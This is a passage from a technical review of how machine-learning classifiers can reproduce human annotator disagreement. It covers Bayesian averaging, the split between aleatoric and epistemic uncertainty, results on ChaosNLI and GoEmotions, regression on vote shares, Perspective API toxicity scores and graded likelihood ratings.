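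The method did better on three hate-speech datasets from other sources, most clearly on HateCheck, where the area rose from 0.570 to 0.726. However, Khurana and colleagues report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each dataset, and a developer with new data would not know which group to choose. Choosing the group on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

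## Bayesian averaging over many models

Many different classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well and still give the same comment different probabilities. A developer who trains only one can't see how much of its prediction is due to chance. Bayesian averaging takes the mean of many such classifiers' predictions. Unlike recalibration, which applies one formula to every prediction, averaging can give different probabilities to two items even if the original classifier gave them the same ones. This could help separate disputed items from clear ones.

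### The posterior over weights

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, written θ. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) usually favors small weights. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to all the training labels, so its negative logarithm is the total cross-entropy loss. The posterior p(θ | D) is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If two settings of the weights have the same prior probability and their total losses differ by 3 nats, the one with the lower loss is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the posterior.

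The Bayesian prediction for a new item x averages over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability. No computer can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers draw k settings and average their predictions:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/k) Σ p(y | x, θ_i)

Drawing the settings is the hard part, and the three methods below do it with different amounts of computing and different degrees of accuracy.

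### Dropout, ensembles and cyclical sampling

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal values at every training step, which stops the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so ten passes over the same comment give ten slightly different predictions to average. The method needs only one trained network. However, the developer chooses the dropout rate, and a higher rate makes the predictions differ more regardless of the data.

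A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, describe the starting weights as a draw from the prior and the training as a search for weights that make the data likely. The ensemble only loosely matches the posterior, because training looks for the best weights near each starting point instead of drawing weights in proportion to their probability. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions correlates at about 0.95 with the variation caused by randomness in training, which was larger than the variation caused by drawing a different training set.

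Cyclical stochastic-gradient sampling follows a single network through a long training run and saves its weights along the way. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used it as follows:

1. Begin a cycle with a large step size α₀ and train normally, so that the weights can move far from where they were.
2. Reduce the step size smoothly. At step t of a cycle with K steps, it is α_t = (α₀/2)[1 + cos(πt/K)].
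3. In the last quarter of the cycle, add random noise to each update: θ ← θ − α_t g + √(2α_t) ε. Here g is the gradient of the total loss plus the penalty from the prior, and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.
4. Save five sets of weights during the noisy phase, then return to the large step size and start the next cycle.

The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss while the noise pushes them away. With small steps and a long enough run, the two balance so that the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Inoshita and Ueno ran eight 2,500-step cycles and discarded the first two cycles, which left 30 sampled networks.

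### Splitting the entropy

Suppose two sampled networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for a yes-or-no item. Their average is (0.7, 0.3), which has an entropy of 0.88 bits (with base-2 logarithms). The networks' own entropies are 0.47 and 1.00 bits, so their mean is 0.73. The difference is 0.15 bits:

total (0.88) = aleatoric (0.73) + epistemic (0.15)

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty attributed to the item itself, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and the formula measures it by how much the sampled networks disagree. Other pairs of predictions have the same average but a different split:

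| Sampled predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

KL divergence, the Brier score and the other fidelity measures depend only on the average, so all three pairs get the same score. The split helps explain why a model is unsure. High aleatoric uncertainty suggests that people would disagree about the item, while high epistemic uncertainty suggests that the model needs more training on similar items.

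The data may not contain enough information to separate disagreement among labellers from the model's own uncertainty. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts a 50 per cent chance that a broken bone needs a cast, for a large group of X-rays that it can't tell apart. Doctors might split evenly on every scan, or half the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. If each scan has one label, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. If each scan has labels from two doctors, the labels differ on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second. Two independent labels for a scan differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of doctors who would say yes, so pairs of labels give a direct estimate of average disagreement.

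A Bayesian model trained on one label per item can report estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, the usual guarantee for these estimates requires that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities and that the sampling is accurate. Developers can rarely check these conditions. Ahdritz and colleagues' method instead learns the mixture of vote splits within groups of similar images. On CIFAR-10H, its estimates of disagreement became more accurate as it used more votes per image, and using more than two gave a clear improvement. These estimates are averages over a group, so they don't show which image in the group people disagree about.

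In practice, the two parts of the entropy tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*) computed both parts for twelve methods on ImageNet photographs and found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

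### Is a sampled network like a sampled person?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bayesian averaging resembles collective opinion. In their analogy, drawing one network from the posterior is like drawing one person from a population, with the randomness of training in place of personal experience. If the analogy held, a developer could average the predictions of a hundred networks instead of collecting labels from a hundred annotators.

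Disagreement among the sampled networks stops matching disagreement among people when there is plenty of data. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes to an item, and a sufficiently flexible network trains on a very large number of individual votes for similar items. Every probable setting of the weights then predicts about 0.6, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is close to zero and the aleatoric part is about 0.97 bits. Counting each network's top label as a vote would give a unanimous yes, even though 40 per cent of people would say no.

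Real ensembles don't behave exactly like the ideal posterior. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between language models predicting the next piece of text. For small models trained for the study, disagreement changed little once the training data passed a moderate amount. Disagreement was lower between larger models. It was proportional to N^−γ for a model with N parameters, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 17 to 37 per cent. How much people disagree about a comment doesn't depend on the size of the model.

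Averaging also can't correct an error that all the networks share. Given enough data, networks trained on the majority label from 25 votes all predict about 0.85 for an item on which annotators split 60–40, and so does their average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call such an error invisible to the ensemble, because comparing the networks can't reveal it.

Averaging can nevertheless improve on the networks' mean score even if none of them resembles a person. KL divergence from the votes is a convex function of the prediction, so the average prediction never scores worse than the networks do on average. Suppose annotators split 90–10 on the item for which the networks predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The networks' KL divergences are 0 and 0.37, which average 0.18, but the averaged prediction scores 0.12. The first network matched the votes exactly, and the second one's error does not reflect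 human opinion. A lower KL divergence after averaging is therefore weak evidence for the analogy between networks and people.

### Polling eight image networks

A more direct test is to count each network's prediction as a vote. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks from three families with one label per image, then tested them on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ consists of face photographs, each labeled by up to ten annotators who chose one of eight expressions.

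| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Networks unanimous | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| Annotators unanimous | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Networks unanimous but annotators divided | 50.4% | 33.5% |

The CIFAR-10H figures exaggerate the contrast between networks and annotators, because a group of eight is much more likely to be unanimous than a group of about 51. If 50 of 51 people called an image a cat, eight people drawn at random from that group would all say "cat" 84 per cent of the time. The FER+ comparison is fairer because the two groups are similar in size, and the networks still agreed about twice as often as the people.

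Singh and Pakrashi conclude that agreement between models does not separate contested images from uncontested ones. This is nearly true of CIFAR-10H, where the networks were unanimous on 93 per cent of the images that annotators agreed about and 78 per cent of those they disagreed about. On FER+, however, the figures were 81 and 46 per cent, so agreement between networks gave some indication of whether annotators agreed.

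The networks' probabilities correlated better with human disagreement than their votes did. On CIFAR-10H, the entropy of the eight networks' votes had a rank correlation of 0.315 with the entropy of the human votes, compared with 0.363 for the average entropy of the networks' predictions. On FER+, the correlations were 0.421 and 0.572. This would be expected if human disagreement is reflected in each network's probabilities rather than in differences between networks. Averaging the entropies of eight networks was only slightly better than using the best single network, which reached 0.347 on CIFAR-10H and 0.554 on FER+.

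Singh and Pakrashi used networks of different designs and left dropout and ordinary ensembles to future work. Mendes, Romano and Garlan had already tried both on CIFAR-10H in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025). The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the human votes was 0.22 with dropout and 0.21 with an ensemble. Training on soft labels raised it to 0.34. In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, nearly all 18 methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of human labels, and no Bayesian method stood out.

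### Distributed NLI

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of whether averaging brings predictions on text closer to people's votes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on about 943,000 sentence pairs with one label each, then tested it on 1,499 items from ChaosNLI-M, the part of ChaosNLI drawn from MNLI. The models' results in the table are averages over ten seeds. The human row is Nie and colleagues' estimate of how closely one group of people would match another.

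| Method | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.80 | 63.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.73 | 62.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | 62.3 |
| Temperature fitted to 100 majority labels | 0.37 | 63.2 |
| Chance | 0.36 | 46.3 |
| Dropout with its rate tuned on 100 soft-labelled items | 0.33 | 49.8 |
| Temperature fitted to 100 soft-labelled items | 0.19 | 63.2 |
| Human estimate | 0.04 | 86 |

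Dropout closed 29 per cent of the gap between the single network and the human estimate, the ensemble closed 9 per cent, and temperature scaling closed 80 per cent. Temperature scaling used a hundred items with a hundred votes each, but ten such items gave almost the same KL divergence (0.194 with ten items, 0.187 with a hundred).

The chance baseline, which scores the same as an even three-way split, also had a lower KL divergence than the single network, the ensemble and standard dropout, because these methods were so overconfident. The same happened on the commonsense-reasoning part of ChaosNLI, but not on the part from SNLI. Dropout did beat chance on ChaosNLI-M when measured by Jensen–Shannon distance (0.273 against 0.302), which limits the penalty for overconfidence.

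Majority voting can't fully explain the overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues note that the SNLI and MNLI training labels are roughly those of individual annotators, since voting mainly served to filter out noisy ones. Training on single votes fits a model to the human label distribution, so the target was approximately right. The fitted networks were still overconfident, and averaging them only partly corrected this.

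Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ensemble did worse than dropout because its members started from the same pretrained weights and remained too similar. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later found support for this in language models that shared the first part of their training and then separated. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed. The problem also affects methods that add variation only at the end of training. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), for example, applies dropout, ensembles and other Bayesian methods to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the large model stays unchanged.

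Raising the dropout rate to 0.3 made the predictions flatter and reduced the KL divergence to 0.33, but accuracy fell from 62.3 to 49.8 per cent. Temperature scaling flattened the predictions without reducing accuracy.

One example shows the weaknesses of both approaches. Its first sentence says that Professor Rogers began her career by clerking for a federal judge, and its second says that her career benefited from the clerkship.

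| | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Dropout gave "follows" only half the probability it should have. Temperature scaling got that label nearly right but gave "contradicts" ten times its vote share, although almost nobody thought clerking had *not* helped her career. Its prediction was still closer overall, with a total variation distance of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for dropout. Across the dataset, predictions after temperature scaling had higher entropy than the human votes, while those from dropout and the ensemble had lower entropy.

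Neither averaging nor scaling fixed the worst mistakes. In one item, the first sentence is "What changed?" and the second is "Nothing changed." Seventy-six per cent of people said that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but the single network gave "contradicts" a probability of 0.99. Most of that network's ten worst predictions were still among the ten worst after either method was applied. If all the networks make the same error on an item, averaging their predictions does not remove it.

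### Cyclical sampling on GoEmotions

Inoshita and Ueno combined Bayesian averaging with soft labels. They used a pretrained RoBERTa network to convert each GoEmotions comment into 768 numbers. They kept this network frozen and trained only one layer of 21,532 weights on top. The alternatives to Bayesian averaging were a single layer, the same layer with dropout, and an ensemble of five layers.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the vote shares, averaged over three seeds (lower is better). The last column was computed on the test comments and the others on the validation comments, but the soft-label scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.001 before scaling.

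| Method | Majority labels | Soft labels | Soft labels, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.520 | 0.535 | 0.482 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.524 | 0.538 | 0.479 |
| Ensemble | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| Cyclical sampling | 0.492 | 0.490 | 0.528 |

Without scaling, cyclical sampling scored 0.490 and the best soft-label alternative 0.528. The difference had the same sign for all three seeds and was statistically significant. However, cyclical sampling was worse calibrated to majority labels than the ensemble, with an expected calibration error of 0.193 compared with 0.107. Inoshita and Ueno attribute this to fidelity, because a prediction that reflects disagreement gives less probability to the top label.

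The fitted temperatures contradict this explanation. The best temperature was 2.0 for cyclical sampling, whose predictions were too sharp for the majority labels, and about 0.7 for the alternatives, whose predictions were too flat. Scaling improved the Brier score against majority labels for all four methods, and the expected calibration error for all but the single layer. However, it made cyclical sampling flatter and less faithful, raising its divergence to 0.528, and made the ensemble sharper and more faithful, lowering its divergence to 0.470. The scaled ensemble had a lower divergence than either the scaled or unscaled version of cyclical sampling.

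Much of the original advantage may therefore come from sharper predictions rather than better estimates of how people would vote. This is partly because Jensen–Shannon divergence favours overconfident predictions when an item has few votes. If an item has one vote and 70 per cent of people would say yes, a prediction of about 0.8 gives the lowest average divergence. Most GoEmotions comments have three votes, so the effect should be smaller there but still present.

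Sharpness could also explain why the three alternatives in the table matched the votes better when they trained on majority labels than on soft ones. Most experiments on soft labels have found the opposite, but they usually involved overconfident networks, which soft labels make less certain. Here the frozen encoder limited the classifiers to an accuracy of about 38 per cent, and their predictions were already too flat, so softer targets may have made the problem worse. The result is weak evidence about soft labels in networks whose encoder can adapt to the task.

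Cyclical sampling did better than the soft-label alternatives on Jensen–Shannon divergence but worse on KL divergence, where it scored 2.33 and they scored 1.51 to 1.54. Inoshita and Ueno nevertheless describe the ordering as the same on both measures. The reason for the reversal is clearest on the 1,544 validation comments for which the dataset's creators had added raters to resolve a disagreement. On these comments, cyclical sampling with majority-label training gave minority emotions almost no probability, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.02 worse than the ensemble's. Its overall advantage on Jensen–Shannon divergence must therefore come from the less disputed comments.

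The sampler also may not have reached the posterior. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 1.31 nats with four cycles to 1.16 with eight and 1.04 with twelve. Once a sampler has settled, extra cycles should make the average more precise without steadily raising or lowering it. Running the sampler until the entropy stopped changing would show whether the posterior itself matches people's votes better than an ensemble does.

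The aleatoric part of the entropy was a better guide to which emotions people disagree about. On the validation comments, its average for each emotion had a rank correlation of 0.49 with annotator disagreement across 23 emotions, compared with 0.29 for the ensemble, both with soft labels. With so few emotions, the estimate of 0.49 is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.10 to 0.78), and the correlation fell to 0.34 on the test comments.

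Inoshita and Ueno also used the epistemic part to choose which comments to label next. After twenty rounds, the classifier's accuracy was between 8 and 30 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent when comments were chosen at random. They think this happened because the method picked too many comments with rare emotions.

### Predicting disagreement directly

If differences between networks don't measure disagreement between people, a developer can train an output to predict that disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that measures epistemic uncertainty by the differences between five prediction layers and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output trained on annotators' disagreement. The table gives rank correlations with that disagreement for the version built on DistilBERT,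 a small language model.

| Method | Restaurant reviews | Hate speech | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.312 | 0.234 | 0.089 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.112 |
| Output trained on disagreement | 0.742 | 0.412 | 0.183 |

The trained output has an advantage because it learned from the quantity it had to predict. Even so, its correlation on GoEmotions was only 0.183. The figure for restaurant reviews may also overstate how well it predicts human disagreement. The target there was the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about an aspect such as noise, and a model can predict much of that by checking whether the review mentions noise. Comparing the extra output with a classifier trained on soft labels would show whether it adds anything, because both need several votes per training item.

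*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the votes themselves. It gives each training item a set of label distributions that are plausible given its annotations, instead of one soft label. The network has a pessimistic and an optimistic output and predicts the range of distributions between them. This range can show how uncertain the label distribution remains after only a few votes, which neither a soft label nor an average over networks makes explicit.

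## Treating labelling as regression

Researchers who study annotator disagreement use "regression" for four different tasks. If the severity levels are numbered from 1 to 3, the five votes on the cyberbullying comment are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

| What the model predicts | Target for this comment |
|---|---|
| A vote share, here the share who call it worse than mild | 0.4 |
| A graded judgement, here the average rating | 1.6 |
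| The amount of disagreement, here the variance of the ratings | 0.64 |
| The parameters of a rating distribution, here its mean and standard deviation | 1.6 and 0.8 |

A vote share and an average rating are easy to confuse when both run from 0 to 1. The vote share is 0.6 if 60 per cent of readers find a reply ironic, but the average rating may also be 0.6 if every reader finds it moderately ironic and nobody disagrees. Predicting the amount of disagreement shows how divided people are, but not which answers they gave.

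### Squared and absolute error on a vote share

On a yes-or-no question, the share p who say yes fixes the whole human label distribution, so predicting p is soft-label training under another name. The model turns one raw score z into a prediction q = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the developer chooses a loss. The formulas below give each loss and its gradient with respect to z:

Cross-entropy: −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), with gradient q − p

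Squared error: (q − p)², with gradient 2(q − p) × q(1 − q)

Absolute error: |q − p|, with gradient q(1 − q) if q is too high and −q(1 − q) if it is too low

All three losses are lowest at q = p. The last two gradients contain the factor q(1 − q), which shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the gradients for an item with a vote share of 0.6.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
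|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.100 | −0.050 | −0.250 |
| 0.1 | −0.500 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| 0.01 | −0.590 | −0.012 | −0.010 |
| 0.001 | −0.599 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Cross-entropy makes its largest corrections to the worst predictions, while squared error barely corrects them. This difference matters little for a new output layer, whose first predictions are usually near 0.5, but it matters more when training starts from a classifier trained on majority labels, which may already be confidently wrong about some items.

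The losses also differ when a model can't tell items apart, because absolute error, like Manhattan distance, favors the median, while cross-entropy and squared error favor the mean. If three replies look the same to the model but have vote shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, cross-entropy and squared error are lowest at a prediction of 0.4, and absolute error is lowest at 0.2. Lowering the prediction from 0.4 reduces the absolute error on two replies and increases it by the same amount on only one, so the total error keeps falling until the prediction reaches 0.2.

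### PromotionGo's irony system

In *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025) built their irony system by fine-tuning XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on each post and its reply, with absolute error as the loss. To enlarge the training set, they had GPT-3.5 translate every exchange into the dataset's nine languages and gave each translation the original vote shares. They also split the data into five parts, trained a network on each, and averaged the five predictions.

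| System | Average Manhattan distance |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | about 0.485 |
| Absolute error | 0.451 |
| Absolute error with translations | 0.411 |
| Absolute error with translations and five networks | 0.392 |

Changing the loss function accounts for a little over a third of the total improvement. The official entry scored 0.428. Opt-ICL, a large language model that predicted each annotator's labels separately, scored 0.422, which Leonardelli and colleagues counted as a statistical tie. Always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data scored 0.518.

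The 0.034 improvement from absolute error could come entirely from predicting medians. For the three look-alike replies, moving the prediction from the mean, 0.4, to the median, 0.2, lowers the average Manhattan distance from 0.53 to 0.40, even though the model has learned nothing new about them. The average Brier score, summed over both labels, worsens from 0.16 to 0.24. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically assessed how absolute error performs on other measures.

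Another of their results casts some doubt on the comparison. KL divergence did substantially worse than cross-entropy as a training loss, and they suggest that it is too sensitive to mismatched distributions. But KL(P||Q) and cross-entropy have the same gradient, so either they used the reversed divergence, or the gap comes from the implementation or from chance. If it comes from the implementation or chance, the gap between cross-entropy and absolute error might too.

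### Toxicity scores as a share of readers

The best-known deployed example of vote-share regression is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten raters judged each training comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters found toxic was labelled 0.6. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model with a regression output, trained with cross-entropy on 38 million records.

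With those labels and that loss, the best possible output is the share of raters who would call the comment toxic, which suggests reading a score of 0.8 as "eight in ten readers would find this toxic". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this reading, arguing that the score corresponds to neither severity nor annotator agreement. It cites Jigsaw's documentation, according to which the scores are normalised to a dataset that is half toxic and half not.

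That adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose a score of 0.8 is right for an evenly mixed dataset, so the evidence from the text gives odds of four to one for "toxic". On a forum where only a tenth of judgments are "toxic", the starting odds are one to nine. Multiplying the two gives odds of four to nine, or a probability of 0.31.

A second problem is that the raters' instructions were broader than Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment, which requires it to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme let raters apply the label if either condition held. Even a model that predicted the raters' votes perfectly would therefore overstate how many people would call a comment toxic under the published definition.

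The scores also changed when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier study that rescored a set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, nearly halving the number labelled toxic. A change that large and one-sided more likely came from the model than from a drift in readers' opinions over the years.

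Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They have also published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the service closes, researchers can still compare these scores with the share of annotators who objected to each text, provided the dataset kept its individual votes.

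### Likelihood on a sliding scale

In the second kind of regression, each annotator gives a number. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took sentence pairs from SNLI and asked people how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Pairs with the same SNLI label could get very different answers. For a man singing into a microphone, SNLI applies the label "neutral" (neither certain nor ruled out) both to the statement that he "performs a song" and to the statement that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, but annotators put the first at 95 per cent and the second at 0.6 per cent.

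People care more about the difference between 0 and 1 per cent than between 50 and 51, so the team built a slider with finer steps near the ends. It had 10,000 positions, and a logistic function converted position x into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − 5000)))

Pilot tests set the steepness β separately for the lower and upper halves. Annotators placed five pairs at a time so they could judge each against the others. Two or three people rated each of 61,597 pairs, and the average became the label.

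Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa, to produce a single output between 0 and 1. They used cross-entropy and found no significant difference when they switched to squared error, as the shared optimum would suggest. To also use the half-million SNLI pairs that had only ordinary labels, they replaced each label with the average rating of pairs that carried it (0.93 for "follows", 0.43 for "neutral" and 0.02 for "contradicts"). They trained the model on these averages, then fine-tuned it on the real ratings.

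| Training data | Pearson correlation, test pairs | Mean squared error, test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with the first sentence hidden | 0.412 | 0.106 |
| Converted SNLI labels only | 0.496 | 0.093 |
| Ratings only | 0.627 | 0.078 |
| Converted labels, then ratings | 0.659 | 0.073 |

The model learned more from about 55,000 graded ratings than from nine times as many converted labels. However, the first row shows that a model that was not given the first sentence still reached a correlation of 0.41, so some of the ratings must be predictable from the second sentence alone.

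To estimate human performance, Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each pair in the development set, a separate set for checking models during training. The averages of these ratings correlated with the original labels at 0.698, compared with 0.676 for the best model on the same pairs. They conclude that the model approaches human performance. The model also had a lower squared error than the human averages, at 0.069 compared with 0.076.

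Neither figure means that the model had little left to learn. Each human average comes from only two or three people, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation between the two sets. If two equally noisy averages correlate at 0.70, a model that predicted the true population average exactly would correlate with either at about √0.70, or 0.84. The model also does better on squared error because its predictions are smooth, while the new panel of three adds its own noise to that of the original labels. The model's mistakes could still be large. It predicted a 0.72 chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast, where people put the chance near zero.

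### A classifier that nearly matched the regression model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a classifier that was not trained on these ratings could predict them. They took the classifier's probability that the second sentence follows from the first as its prediction, both before and after temperature scaling on ChaosNLI votes.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
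| Classifier, unadjusted | 0.549 | 0.642 |
| Classifier with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| Classifier, temperature fitted to SNLI items | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Classifier, temperature fitted to MNLI items | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| Regression model trained on the ratings | 0.676 | 0.681 |

The best classifier came within 0.02 of the regression model. Most of its gain came from making predictions less extreme rather than ordering the pairs better. Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the predictions, rose by 0.11. Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order, rose by 0.02 with one temperature and fell slightly with the other.

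The comparison favors the classifier in one respect, because it used RoBERTa-large, a stronger network than the BERT used for regression. The regression figure is the one Chen and colleagues had already reported. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the ratings would show how much the ratings add when the network is the same.

However, Zhou and colleagues used only the classifier's probability of "follows", which probably made the classifier perform worse. A clearly "neutral" pair gets a low probability of "follows", just like a contradiction, although people rate neutral pairs at 43 per cent on average. Weighting all three probabilities by Chen and colleagues' average ratings for each label would fix this. For a prediction of 0.05 for "follows", 0.90 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "contradicts", the weighted figure is 0.43 instead of 0.05.

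The correlation suggests that people are more likely to say a sentence follows when they individually find it more probable. It can't show that the two numbers mean the same thing, because the share of people who say "follows" is not a degree of likelihood. Zhou and colleagues left out squared error for this reason. Developers may not have to collect graded ratings if they need only a rough ranking by likelihood, but they still have to if they need the likelihoods themselves.

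### What an average leaves out

If four people rate one comment 3, 3, 3 and 3, and four people rate another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both comments have an average rating of 3. Predicting 3 minimizes squared error for both, so a regression model with one output should give them the same prediction. The disagreement about the second comment shows up only in its mean squared error, which training cannot reduce below 4.

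In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) object that the SNLI likelihood ratings can hide disagreement between annotators. If one annotator finds an inference very likely and another finds it very unlikely, the average is a medium likelihood that neither believes, and two or three ratings are too few to reveal the split. Their new dataset, ProbCOPA, has 25 to 30 ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 210 short inferences, such as whether crops perished after a drought.

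In this dataset, an average rating near the middle of the scale almost always meant that people disagreed. Ratings clustered tightly for some very likely and very unlikely inferences, but people never closely agreed that an inference had a medium likelihood. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with a mean of m can't have a variance above m(100 − m), so the standard deviation can reach 50 when the mean is 50 but only 22 when the mean is 95. This limit explains why people agree at the ends of the scale, but not why they never closely agreed in the middle, since everyone could have given an item a 50.

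When annotators disagreed, their ratings usually formed one broad peak rather than two separate groups. A statistical test did not reject a single peak for any of the 210 items, although with fewer than 30 ratings per item it could easily miss a small second group. Kamath and colleagues note that earlier work did find items with two peaks in SNLI and similar datasets, and they suggest that sharp splits may depend on the choice of items.

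Sentence similarity seems messier. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) introduced a dataset of about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs with about ten ratings each, and found that neither a single number nor a single normal distribution fits the ratings adequately.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

A simple repair is to give the model two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it on each person's rating r with the loss for a normal distribution:

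L = ½ log σ² + (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

When ratings fall far from the mean, a larger variance reduces the second term but increases the first. For ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the best outputs are a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. For four ratings of 3, the best mean is 3 and the loss falls without limit as the variance approaches zero, so developers have to set a minimum variance.

The variance measures human disagreement only if the training data contain the individual ratings and the model can tell the items apart. If the same model is trained on averages, its variance shows how far those averages tend to fall from its predictions, which is the model's own error. If the model can't distinguish a comment that everyone rates 1 from one that everyone rates 5, its best variance is again 4, although nobody disagreed about either. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* reports a failure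 of this sort in existing similarity models, whose variance reflected their confidence over the whole dataset rather than people's disagreement about particular pairs.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favor the ones people prefer. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't distinguish a slight preference that nearly everyone shares from strong, opposing preferences.

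A variance can separate the two cases, but only if the data include how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose people's ratings of how much better answer A is than answer B follow a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s. The share who prefer A is then Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 69 per cent both when d = 0.5 and s = 1 and when d = 2 and s = 4, although opinions are far more spread out in the second distribution. Votes for A or B on this pair therefore cannot distinguish the two distributions.

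### Two ways to predict a whole rating scale

In *Beyond Averages*, Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025) compared two ways of predicting how ratings spread over a scale. They recovered the individual ratings from a 2015 competition on sentence similarity and named the dataset Soft-STS-15. It contains 7,890 sentence pairs scored from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). All their models were RoBERTa-large networks.

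The first method keeps ordinary regression on the average rating and adds the spread afterwards. If the predicted average is μ, each rating k from 0 to 5 gets a probability proportional to

exp(−(k − μ)² / (2σ²))

This is a normal distribution cut off at the ends of the scale. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, a rating of 3 gets a probability of 0.40 and its two neighbours get 0.24 each. A larger σ flattens the distribution but leaves a single peak, so the method can't reproduce the ratings 1, 1, 5 and 5. Those four ratings have a standard deviation of 2, while the method's widest distribution, which gives all six points on the scale the same probability, has a standard deviation of 1.7.

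The second method has a separate output for each rating and trains them with the ordinal log-loss. For one person's rating r, this loss charges the model for every other rating to which it gives probability, and charges more for distant ones:

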